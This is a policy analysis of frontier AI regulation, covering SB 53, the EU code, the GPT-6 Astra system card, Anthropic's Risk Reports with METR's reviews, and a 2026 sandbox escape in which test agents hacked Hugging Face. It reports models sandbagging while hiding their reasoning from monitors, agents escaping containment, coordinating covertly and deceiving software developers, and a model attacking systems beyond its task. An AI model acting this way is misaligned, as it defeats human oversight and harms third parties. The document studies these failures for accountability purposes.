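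The compliance framework has changed three times. Its changelog lists versions dated December 2025 and March, June and July 2026, but when Zhu collected the documents, the portal hosting them offered only the latest. The three earlier versions are the only documents on Zhu's list that could not be retrieved.

The missing texts matter because the changelog entries are brief. In March, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four of its risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". In June it revised the thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons, and in July it revised the research threshold again. The entries don't record whether any threshold went up or down. The redlined versions of the voluntary policy, which Anthropic was changing in parallel, offer some clues.

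To decide whether Anthropic had followed its framework in April 2026, the California Attorney General would have to read the version in force at the time, which the public can no longer download. The AI Office is better placed because signatories of the EU code must send it each update.

### Why neither law requires a list

SB 53 requires developers to justify a material modification to their safety framework within 30 days, but they only have to explain why they made the change, and the law doesn't define a material modification. In its June entry, Anthropic wrote that it revised the weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", a reason that could apply equally well to a stricter threshold or a looser one.

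The EU code goes a little further, requiring signatories to supply a changelog with each update that explains how and why the framework changed. But a statement such as "we made our testing requirements less prescriptive" arguably explains how, without identifying which requirements changed. A developer can comply with either rule and still leave most of its changes unidentified. In Zhu's sample, the strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent for the five after it. The sample is too small to show that the law made things worse, but it shows no sign of improvement.

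xAI may not have met even the existing duty. It revised its framework on 30 June 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, and Zhu counted 44 material changes but found no changelog, post or statement about them. One change replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a test with general criteria. A justification may exist somewhere Zhu did not look, but if it was that hard to find, it is of little use to the public.

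### Should developers have to list every change?

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would automatically meet this requirement.

The case for a list of changes is strongest in California, where the two staff proposed for Cal OES's reporting channels can't be expected to compare long documents line by line. A list would also give enforcers something definite to check, because whether it omits a deleted promise is closer to a matter of fact than whether a justification is adequate. A false or misleading list could break SB 53's ban on such statements.

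One reasonable objection is that the developer would still decide which changes were material and in which direction they went, and honest people will disagree about this, as Zhu's coders did. Another is that some developers might write fewer or vaguer commitments to have less to list. A third is that software can produce a redline in seconds if both versions are available, so requiring companies to produce one may seem unnecessary.

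The last objection shows that the law should first require every old version to stay online. That would cost almost nothing and would have prevented the problem with Anthropic's compliance framework. But it wouldn't be enough for a complete rewrite, because a redline of version 3.0 would mark nearly every line. Zhu also acknowledges that a redline doesn't show which edits are material, and that even a careful reader of the 3.1 redline could not have learned the direction of two of the five changes from anything Anthropic published. A short list of changes is more useful in such cases, so I would not let either one substitute for the other.

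Listing changes would take little work. Version 3.1 would have needed five entries and version 3.0 would have needed 86, which is a few pages. If the list showed that a developer had loosened a threshold, the AI Office could ask whether the new framework still met the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce risk. California officials could ask the developer why it made the change, but they would have no grounds to object to the answer because SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds.

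## GPT-6 Astra: a published safety report and the complaint that it breaks California law

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September 2026, eight months after SB 53 took effect. The system card it published that day has more than 50 figures and covers far more than California requires. But within two weeks a watchdog group accused the company of breaking SB 53, because the card lacked an assessment that OpenAI had promised in its framework.

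### What OpenAI published

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August, four weeks before the release. Its post *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. SB 53 doesn't require such notice. A second post, *Path to Astra*, explained OpenAI's test for the top level and said that a group of testers would get the advanced hacking abilities first.

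On release day, OpenAI published a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), and the full report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI rated Astra on the three kinds of dangerous capability covered by its Preparedness Framework. Astra was rated Critical, the top level, in cybersecurity, High, one level down, in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to do AI research. OpenAI's reporting on self-improvement is largely voluntary under SB 53.

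OpenAI has since edited the card and logged the changes by date. On 9 September it added caveats to the results on the model's behaviour and removed a chart comparing metrics, to reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the test wrongly. These entries are more specific than most of the framework changelogs that Zhu examined, but the deleted chart is available only in old copies of the card.

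### How Astra came to be rated Critical

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI relied on automated tests and on experiments supervised by its own experts. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score may be inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different, published flaw from its training data. The company therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor,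 GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unreported flaws.

On a new internal test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses to contain its models, while Sol broke through one.

The card doesn't specify a score on any of these tests that would make a model Critical. The rating depends more on the supervised experiments, in which Astra attacked real, widely used software, including a browser and an operating system kernel. Irregular, an outside security lab, gave a more cautious assessment. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of attempts.

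The first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two. A strict reader could conclude that this is thin evidence for rating Astra Critical, but waiting for more successes would have been much worse, because the rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards even for its own staff's use of the model.

### A browser attack and a virology test

The table sets one result in each field against the items that a reader needs in order to judge a test.

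| Item | Attack on a browser | Virology troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find unknown flaws and use them to run code outside the browser's sandbox; product and method withheld | 322 questions from SecureBio on laboratory problems; no example |
| Model version | Astra; no mention of whether refusals were active | Astra with refusals active; a second score adjusts for them |
| Elicitation | OpenAI's Codex agent software, up to 64 sub-agents, web access, source code, debuggers | A general statement covering all the tests |
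| Number of attempts | Not stated | Apparently one per question, from a label in the card's appendix |
| Human baseline | None | 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1 per cent |
| Threshold | "Many" hardened systems | 31 per cent, roughly the score of an expert in the top fifth |
| Fail condition | None | None |

In the browser test, OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra but not give it ideas. It produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

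The card doesn't report how many attempts Astra made. This matters less for a success than for a failure, since one success shows that the model can do the task, but it still affects how worried an official should be. If Astra succeeded on its first try, any group with the same access could probably repeat the attack within two days. If it succeeded once in twenty tries, the attack would cost far more. The card also doesn't include the price of running 64 sub-agents for 41 hours or an estimate of how long a skilled human team would need.

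OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the product's name, because the flaws might still be unfixed. It also sent reports to the software's maintainers, so a government could check the claim by asking them what they received.

Astra scored 55.8 per cent on the virology test, well above the 31 per cent threshold. OpenAI used SecureBio's harder format, on which o3 had scored 44 per cent. SecureBio also tested a pre-release version of Astra and got 57.8 per cent, excluding questions the model refused. OpenAI's score therefore has independent support, which few other numbers in the card have.

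Refusals complicate several of the other biology results. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound. This raised Astra's virology score to 63.1 per cent but did not change the verdict. It did change the verdict on a set of 60 questions about practical know-how. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63 per cent, and refused 16. The threshold was 80 per cent, or 48 questions, so Astra would have needed 10 of the 16 refused questions to reach it. Counting all 16 as correct gives 90 per cent.

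That is a cautious assumption, but OpenAI could have replaced it with a measurement. It used a version of Astra without refusals in the tests for the Critical level in biology. For these questions, it published results only from the version that refuses.

A regulator could infer from the biology results that Astra is better than most specialists at written questions about what went wrong in an experiment, but not that a novice with Astra would succeed in a laboratory. Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level. OpenAI calls its High rating precautionary because studies of people doing real lab work might change it.

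The finding that Astra is below Critical in biology is harder to assess. OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, in which the model predicts unpublished experimental results, such as which of several bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells. Astra missed all four thresholds. It came closest on a test about engineered viral shells, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The thresholds for the three new tests came partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI calls them preliminary. It does not say whether it set them before seeing Astra's scores.

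### Reasoning that monitors can no longer rely on

Before it answers or acts, a model such as Astra writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought. Automated monitors check this text for signs that the model is about to misbehave. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's and that Astra has more control over what goes into it.

To measure that control, researchers gave models a question and a rule about how to reason, such as alternating capital and small letters. Astra followed the rule in 60.9 per cent of passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a desk and still gave the right answer.

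A model with this much control could hide a plan, and OpenAI tested one case that bears directly on safety reports. It told Astra and Sol to do badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor reading their reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. On a coding test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

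In these tests Astra underperformed because OpenAI told it to, and there is no evidence that it held back on its own in the tests of biology or self-improvement. But a developer that reports a model is below a threshold is assuming that the model tried. Astra found 32 of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's past research experiments, which OpenAI put below its High threshold for self-improvement. An official checking whether 32 was the model's best effort would get less help from its written reasoning than a year earlier. The EU code requires signatories to try to rule out deliberate underperformance, so the AI Office has grounds to ask OpenAI how it did so.

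Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did better, catching every attack on a decoy server in one experiment and nearly all sabotage in another. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text, but it doesn't yet know why Astra's control over its reasoning has grown. It promises not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well, but it doesn't specify the limit.

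SB 53 does not clearly require any of this, and OpenAI listed the decline in monitoring among the seven headline points of its safety overview. The card therefore includes more than flattering results.

### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) focuses on OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI committed to assessing every new model in all four categories and placing it in a tier from one to three. Each tier requires particular safeguards.

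OpenAI gave no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July, or for Astra. Its system cards use the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The Midas Project therefore argues that OpenAI never published the loss-of-control assessment it had promised, even though it was warning about that danger that summer after its agents had broken out of a test environment.

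This may violate SB 53 in two ways. The law requires a large developer to follow its own framework and to publish a summary of the risk assessments it carries out under that framework. If OpenAI never assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier, it seems to have broken the first rule. If it assigned one but didn't publish it, it seems to have broken the second, because the law lists loss of control as a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't list manipulation, so it is harder to argue that the missing manipulation tier breaks the second rule. The main text of the Astra card also contains no test of large-scale manipulation.

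OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. When it published that document, OpenAI similarly said that it applied relevant parts of its existing approach to regulatory duties. On this view, the tests in the system card are the assessment and the May document is a guide to them.

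The defence has some force. Forlini writes that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four categories, but the Astra card has long sections on hacking and biology, and its chapters on the model's behaviour and on monitoring cover much of what "loss of control" means. A court might accept them as a summary. The Midas Project's better point is that without a tier, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which safeguards the company owed, and so whether it applied them. Much would depend on the framework's exact wording, because a promise to assign a tier is narrower than a promise to publish one.

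The EU code requires its signatories, which include OpenAI, to assess the same four categories of risk. OpenAI may therefore have given the tiers to the AI Office in its confidential Model Report. If so, EU officials would have the assessment but the Californian public would not, even though California law requires a public summary.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or $3 million if a court counted each release as a separate violation. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, argues that the law lets companies write their own rules and requires only that they follow them. OpenAI's rule was specific enough for a small non-profit to notice the gap by reading public documents. OpenAI could avoid the problem with future models by deleting the tiers and publishing a reason within 30 days.

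### The earlier complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February, claiming that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety commitments. Fortune (2026) described the case as a possible first test of SB 53. OpenAI maintained that a statement in the model's safety report had only clarified ambiguous wording in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project replied that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before a release.

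The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Declining to confirm or deny is normal practice for prosecutors, but it leaves other developers without guidance because they can't tell whether the office rejected the complaint, is still working on it or never took it up. By September OpenAI had a second framework in force, and the dispute had shifted from what one document meant to which of the two OpenAI had to follow.

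### What the British government's testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Astra before its release. OpenAI summarised the results in the card, and the institute published its own account on 28 September.

The institute's findings on monitoring support OpenAI's. Astra obeyed rules about its reasoning in 93 per cent of the institute's samples, against 48 per cent for Sol. Astra could also solve, without writing down any reasoning, half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol reached that success rate only on problems that take under 4 minutes. The institute had too little time to test whether Astra would evade a monitor during a long task, and made no claim about that.

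The institute's findings on Astra's behaviour qualify OpenAI's. One of the card's headline claims is that Astra is better than Sol at staying within the limits of its task. In OpenAI's main test of this, a model faced very hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a decoy server. Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. The institute gave Astra hard hacking problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects that had nothing to do with the task. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive the projects' developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust.

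UK AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's summary described the attacks and gave a figure of 60 in 499 runs for one version of the instructions, but it did not compare Astra with earlier models. OpenAI may not have had the comparison when it published the card. Someone who read only the card would have learned that Astra behaved better than Sol on hard hacking tasks. The test that suggested otherwise was published 25 days later.

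The two results can both be right. OpenAI's decoy test covered only two planted servers, and the company warns that a result of zero is limited evidence about other settings. The institute's simulation also has a weakness, because Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was fake. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the finding matters much less. The institute was running further experiments on this. It noted that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted outside their permitted limits.

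The attacks fell sharply, to 2 in 500 runs, when the institute stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits. At that rate, a developer running a thousand such agents at once could still expect about four attacks.

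## Anthropic's risk reports and the outsiders who reviewed them

Anthropic issues a system card with each model, as OpenAI does. Since October 2025 it has also published longer reports in which it argues, risk by risk, how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. It has let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read unpublished material behind these reports and publish criticisms of them. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires developers to accept public criticism.

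### Reports that argue a case

Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers Anthropic's models together and reaches a conclusion about each kind of risk. The first dates from February 2026, shortly after version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced the reports. In it, Anthropic set out to assess the danger given both what its models could do and the protections it had in place. Williams and Freund explain that the reports also give the company's reasons for continuing to develop and release its models, so officials have an argument to test as well as a set of scores.

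Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The company disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public would not have learned about such a model under SB 53, because summaries of internal use go to Cal OES in confidence. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from very low to low.

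The most serious disclosure concerned biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have blocked dangerous help were off for 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its risk assessment afterwards, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog rud.is. The company chose to report a failure that outsiders had little chance of finding, but until April 2026 anyone relying on the February report was relying on a safeguard that was missing from these chats.

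The Risk Reports do not treat cyberattacks as a core category. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this is odd, and it looks odder now that OpenAI has rated Astra Critical in that category.

### What the public version leaves out

The February report's table of contents lists an appendix whose title and text are redacted. Anthropic had earlier published two narrower reports on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as corrupting its successor's training data. In those reports, Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred.

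Anthropic's cuts to its first sabotage report covered how it filters data and trains models, how one model generation differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. It removed five passages from the second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and accepted the decisions, with small reservations. METR thought one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside.

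Redactions are a poor guide to how much a developer has withheld, because a developer can leave information out without redacting it. METR had no specific redactions to judge in the February Risk Report's section on automated research, yet Anthropic's argument there depended on private tests and a staff survey that it had only summarised. SB 53's rule on redactions has the same weakness.

### What METR received

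METR published three reviews between October 2025 and May 2026.

| | First sabotage report | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | February Risk Report, research section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage? | The same, for Opus 4.6 | Could Opus 4.6 or a weaker model cause a catastrophe by automating research? |
| Start and publication | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | 6 March to 8 May 2026 |
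| Unpublished material | Full report, draft internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some results of monitoring for faster research |
| METR's view of the risk | Low | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
| Main objection | The model might pursue bad aims without revealing them in its written reasoning | The model might recognise tests as tests; little evidence on the limits of its abilities | The evidence does not establish the conclusion |

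METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, but it disputed much of the reasoning. An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. Anthropic then revised its report, and the published review listed 12, three of them significant.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company's policy might later impose. METR's review of it is the clearest example of a reviewer finding an error. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had penalised the model during training for writing down bad intentions. Such penalties could teach a model to hide those intentions. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might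 not have been negligible, and changed the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also describes an attempt to check Anthropic's answers with staff who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact employees privately. By publication METR had interviewed one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. One interview is weak evidence, but SB 53 gives officials no comparable right to interview staff.

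METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, although the estimate was material to METR's assessment. Anthropic redacted the estimate from the public report, and METR thought the redaction was appropriate.

In the second review, the correction came from Anthropic, which told METR privately that a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably did worse than the published result. This was mildly reassuring about the model, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes that it also made the reviewers slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

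### Sixteen employees

The sharpest dispute was over the February Risk Report. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. Because those tests could no longer show that a model fell short, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

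Three employees answered that this was likely, and two answered that it was already possible. Anthropic asked those five about their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 negative answers, four of them after a follow-up, and one missing answer.

The answers were also too coarse to support the conclusion that the risk was very low. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1 per cent.

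Other faults pushed the survey's results in the same direction. Its title named the safety level in question, and its opening line told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule that level in or out. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

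METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. Relying on public use is awkward for a regulator, because that evidence is available only after release.

METR (2026) published two versions of this review and told readers to prefer the original. The other version omits the original's complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. Publishing both allowed for the correction while keeping a public record of the mistake.

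### The terms of the reviews

METR worked under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked each review before publication. Anthropic asked for no changes in 2025. METR reworded one minor point in the Opus 4.6 review because it revealed too much about how the model's training differed from its predecessor's. Anthropic removed nothing from the third review.

Anthropic also had a general veto over publication of both 2026 reviews. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous, which gave Anthropic some reason not to use it. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future. Because the 2025 checklist answers are confidential, officials can read only METR's opinion of them.

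METR's limited expertise also restricted its review. Anthropic's argument assumed that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity, and METR said it lacked the knowledge to judge whether this was true. METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The eleven-month gap in the filters was still open during part of METR's review of the research section.

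### How far Claude speeds up Anthropic's research

In its review, METR also pointed out that Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. If AI systems did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without full automation. This matters to governments because faster development gives them less time to prepare for each new model.

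Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the developers. In September 2026 Anthropic published an internal measure, the R&D Automation Index. It put the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

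That month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 sounds much less dramatic, since it reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of research. Anthropic had reached similar conclusions over the summer. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, it put that model below its threshold for dramatic acceleration and judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

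The index and the system card can both be right because the share of work Claude does is different from how much faster the work goes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, one task after another, and Claude takes over tasks that used to fill 26 of them. Even if Claude finished its tasks instantly, the other 74 days would remain, and the project would go about 1.35 times as fast (100/74). To double the pace, people would also have to finish the remaining work in 50 days instead of 74, about a third less time.

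This calculation simplifies real research. Claude also helps with work that people lead, which would raise the estimated speed-up. Limited computing power would lower it, because experiments have to wait however clever the researcher is, and so would any work Claude leads that nobody would otherwise have done. The calculation shows only that a 26 per cent share is compatible with a speed-up well below twofold. If the share reached 50 per cent, Claude's part alone could in principle double the pace.

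The finding of no doubling is the better guide to how Anthropic's models affect the pace of research today, because it addresses that question directly. It is still a judgement, since Anthropic has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, which nobody observed. METR distrusts people's impressions of such things. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster when they had been 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since, but that doesn't show that people have become better at judging their effect.

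The index is more useful as a warning. It has risen so steeply since February that a regulator should ask for new figures every month or two, even if the level is wrong by several points. The regulator would first need to know whether the same model rated both months using the same instructions, because a more generous rater could account for part of the rise. It could also ask independent researchers to rate a random sample. With a sample of 200 pieces of work, a 26 per cent share would have a margin of error of about six points either way, which is small enough to tell whether the true figure is closer to 10 or 40.

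California has little leverage to ask for this. SB 53 largely leaves out faster research, so its ban on false statements might not cover the index. The AI Office has more leverage because the EU code counts models that improve other models as part of loss of control.

### Who chooses the reviewer

Anthropic's experience is good evidence that voluntary review is useful. METR found that an answer about training was wrong and that a survey summary had miscounted a response. The two staff proposed for Cal OES could hardly have found these errors, because the state does not receive the survey questions and has no right to ask for them. In March 2026, METR also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. A company that expects competent criticism also has a reason to write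 its reports more carefully.

However, Anthropic decided which reviewer to invite, what to show it and when. A developer with a worse report could choose not to invite a reviewer. Buyers in Grossman's market would treat that choice as bad news, but it is hard to interpret while few companies publish such reports. The timing also weakened the reviews. By May 2026, when METR published its verdict on Opus 4.6 and automated research, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

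Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted", as Williams and Freund explain. A highly capable model is roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, so Anthropic's own finding on how much a model could speed up that progress partly determines whether it must admit a reviewer. Anthropic also writes the policy's rules on how reviewers are chosen, what they can access and when they do their reviews.

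In April 2026, Anthropic authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose its directors, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This is a real check, but the trust had not used it for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about that report, and he urged the trust to use it next time. METR reviewed the report's sections on misalignment and automated research. It published the reviews on 20 October and 5 November, about ten and twelve weeks after the report came out and after Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. Neither review covered the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had disclosed the gap in its filters.

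## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: what incident reporting told governments

Anthropic decided for itself when to disclose the gap in its filters, but OpenAI had less choice in July 2026 because the company its agents attacked noticed the intrusion first.

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got online and broke into the production database of the model-sharing site Hugging Face (City & State Pennsylvania, 2026). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July.

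### Who learned what, and when

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology firms, points out that Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day, in a statement that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reported. The public learned of the attack three days after it ended and of the attacker's probable identity five days after that. The FBI also became involved, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an incident database entry with a machine-written summary.

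A European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and announced this on 21 July, so the Commission can't have learned of OpenAI's incident much more than a day before the public.

It is less clear what California knew. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to the newsletter Shopifreaks, which relayed a Politico report in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This could mean that OpenAI called his office before 21 July or that his office called OpenAI afterwards. Bonta had a separate reason to be in touch with OpenAI, because he had helped to clear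 its corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety.

Other states knew about the incident only from the news. In August a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They based this on "facts already in the public record", as City & State Pennsylvania quotes the letter. The Iowa Attorney General's Office, which joined the coalition, wanted OpenAI to be more transparent about the attack.

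On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, that Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, and that the incidents dated back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Nobody outside the company seems to have connected these intrusions with Claude for about three months.

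### What the outside inquiries added

OpenAI's first account, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the next day, was that its software had broken out of a test and hacked another firm to get the answers to the test questions. The DIGITAL SME Alliance complained that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, published their own. METR found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR also disagreed with the first explanation of the motive. In its view, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and stealing the answers was secondary.

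These findings change what a regulator should ask for. If the problem was a model that stole an answer key, OpenAI could largely fix it by storing answer keys somewhere else. A group of several hundred agents that recruits members through a hidden channel calls for barriers between agents and for monitors that read their messages to each other. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank cep, that it may be possible to detect trouble in one agent's written reasoning, but that this is different from raising a useful alarm across millions of runs. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, a million runs would produce a thousand false alarms, and staff would have to find the real one among them while the attack went on.

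The outside inquiries had limits. METR described its investigation as brief, it could see only what OpenAI allowed, and its report came more than six weeks after the attack. No law required OpenAI to give outside investigators access. But a government that relied on OpenAI's statement of 21 July would have misunderstood the motive and known little about how many agents were involved. Any duty to report incidents therefore needs to include a duty to correct the first report.

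### The two reporting duties

California and the EU both require developers to report incidents to a government office. The table sets out the main terms, including the deadlines in the EU code of practice.

| | SB 53 | AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Developers of models with systemic risk |
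| Recipient | Cal OES | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | "Without undue delay" in the Act; in the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Emergency | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The shorter deadlines above |
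| Contents | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether it involved internal use | The chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, a root-cause analysis and the response |
| Later reports | The developer may amend its report | An update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |
| What the public gets | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Nothing |

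The EU's rules require much more than SB 53, including updates every four weeks. Those updates would have given OpenAI a chance to correct its account of the motive, whereas under SB 53 a developer can leave a mistaken first report uncorrected.

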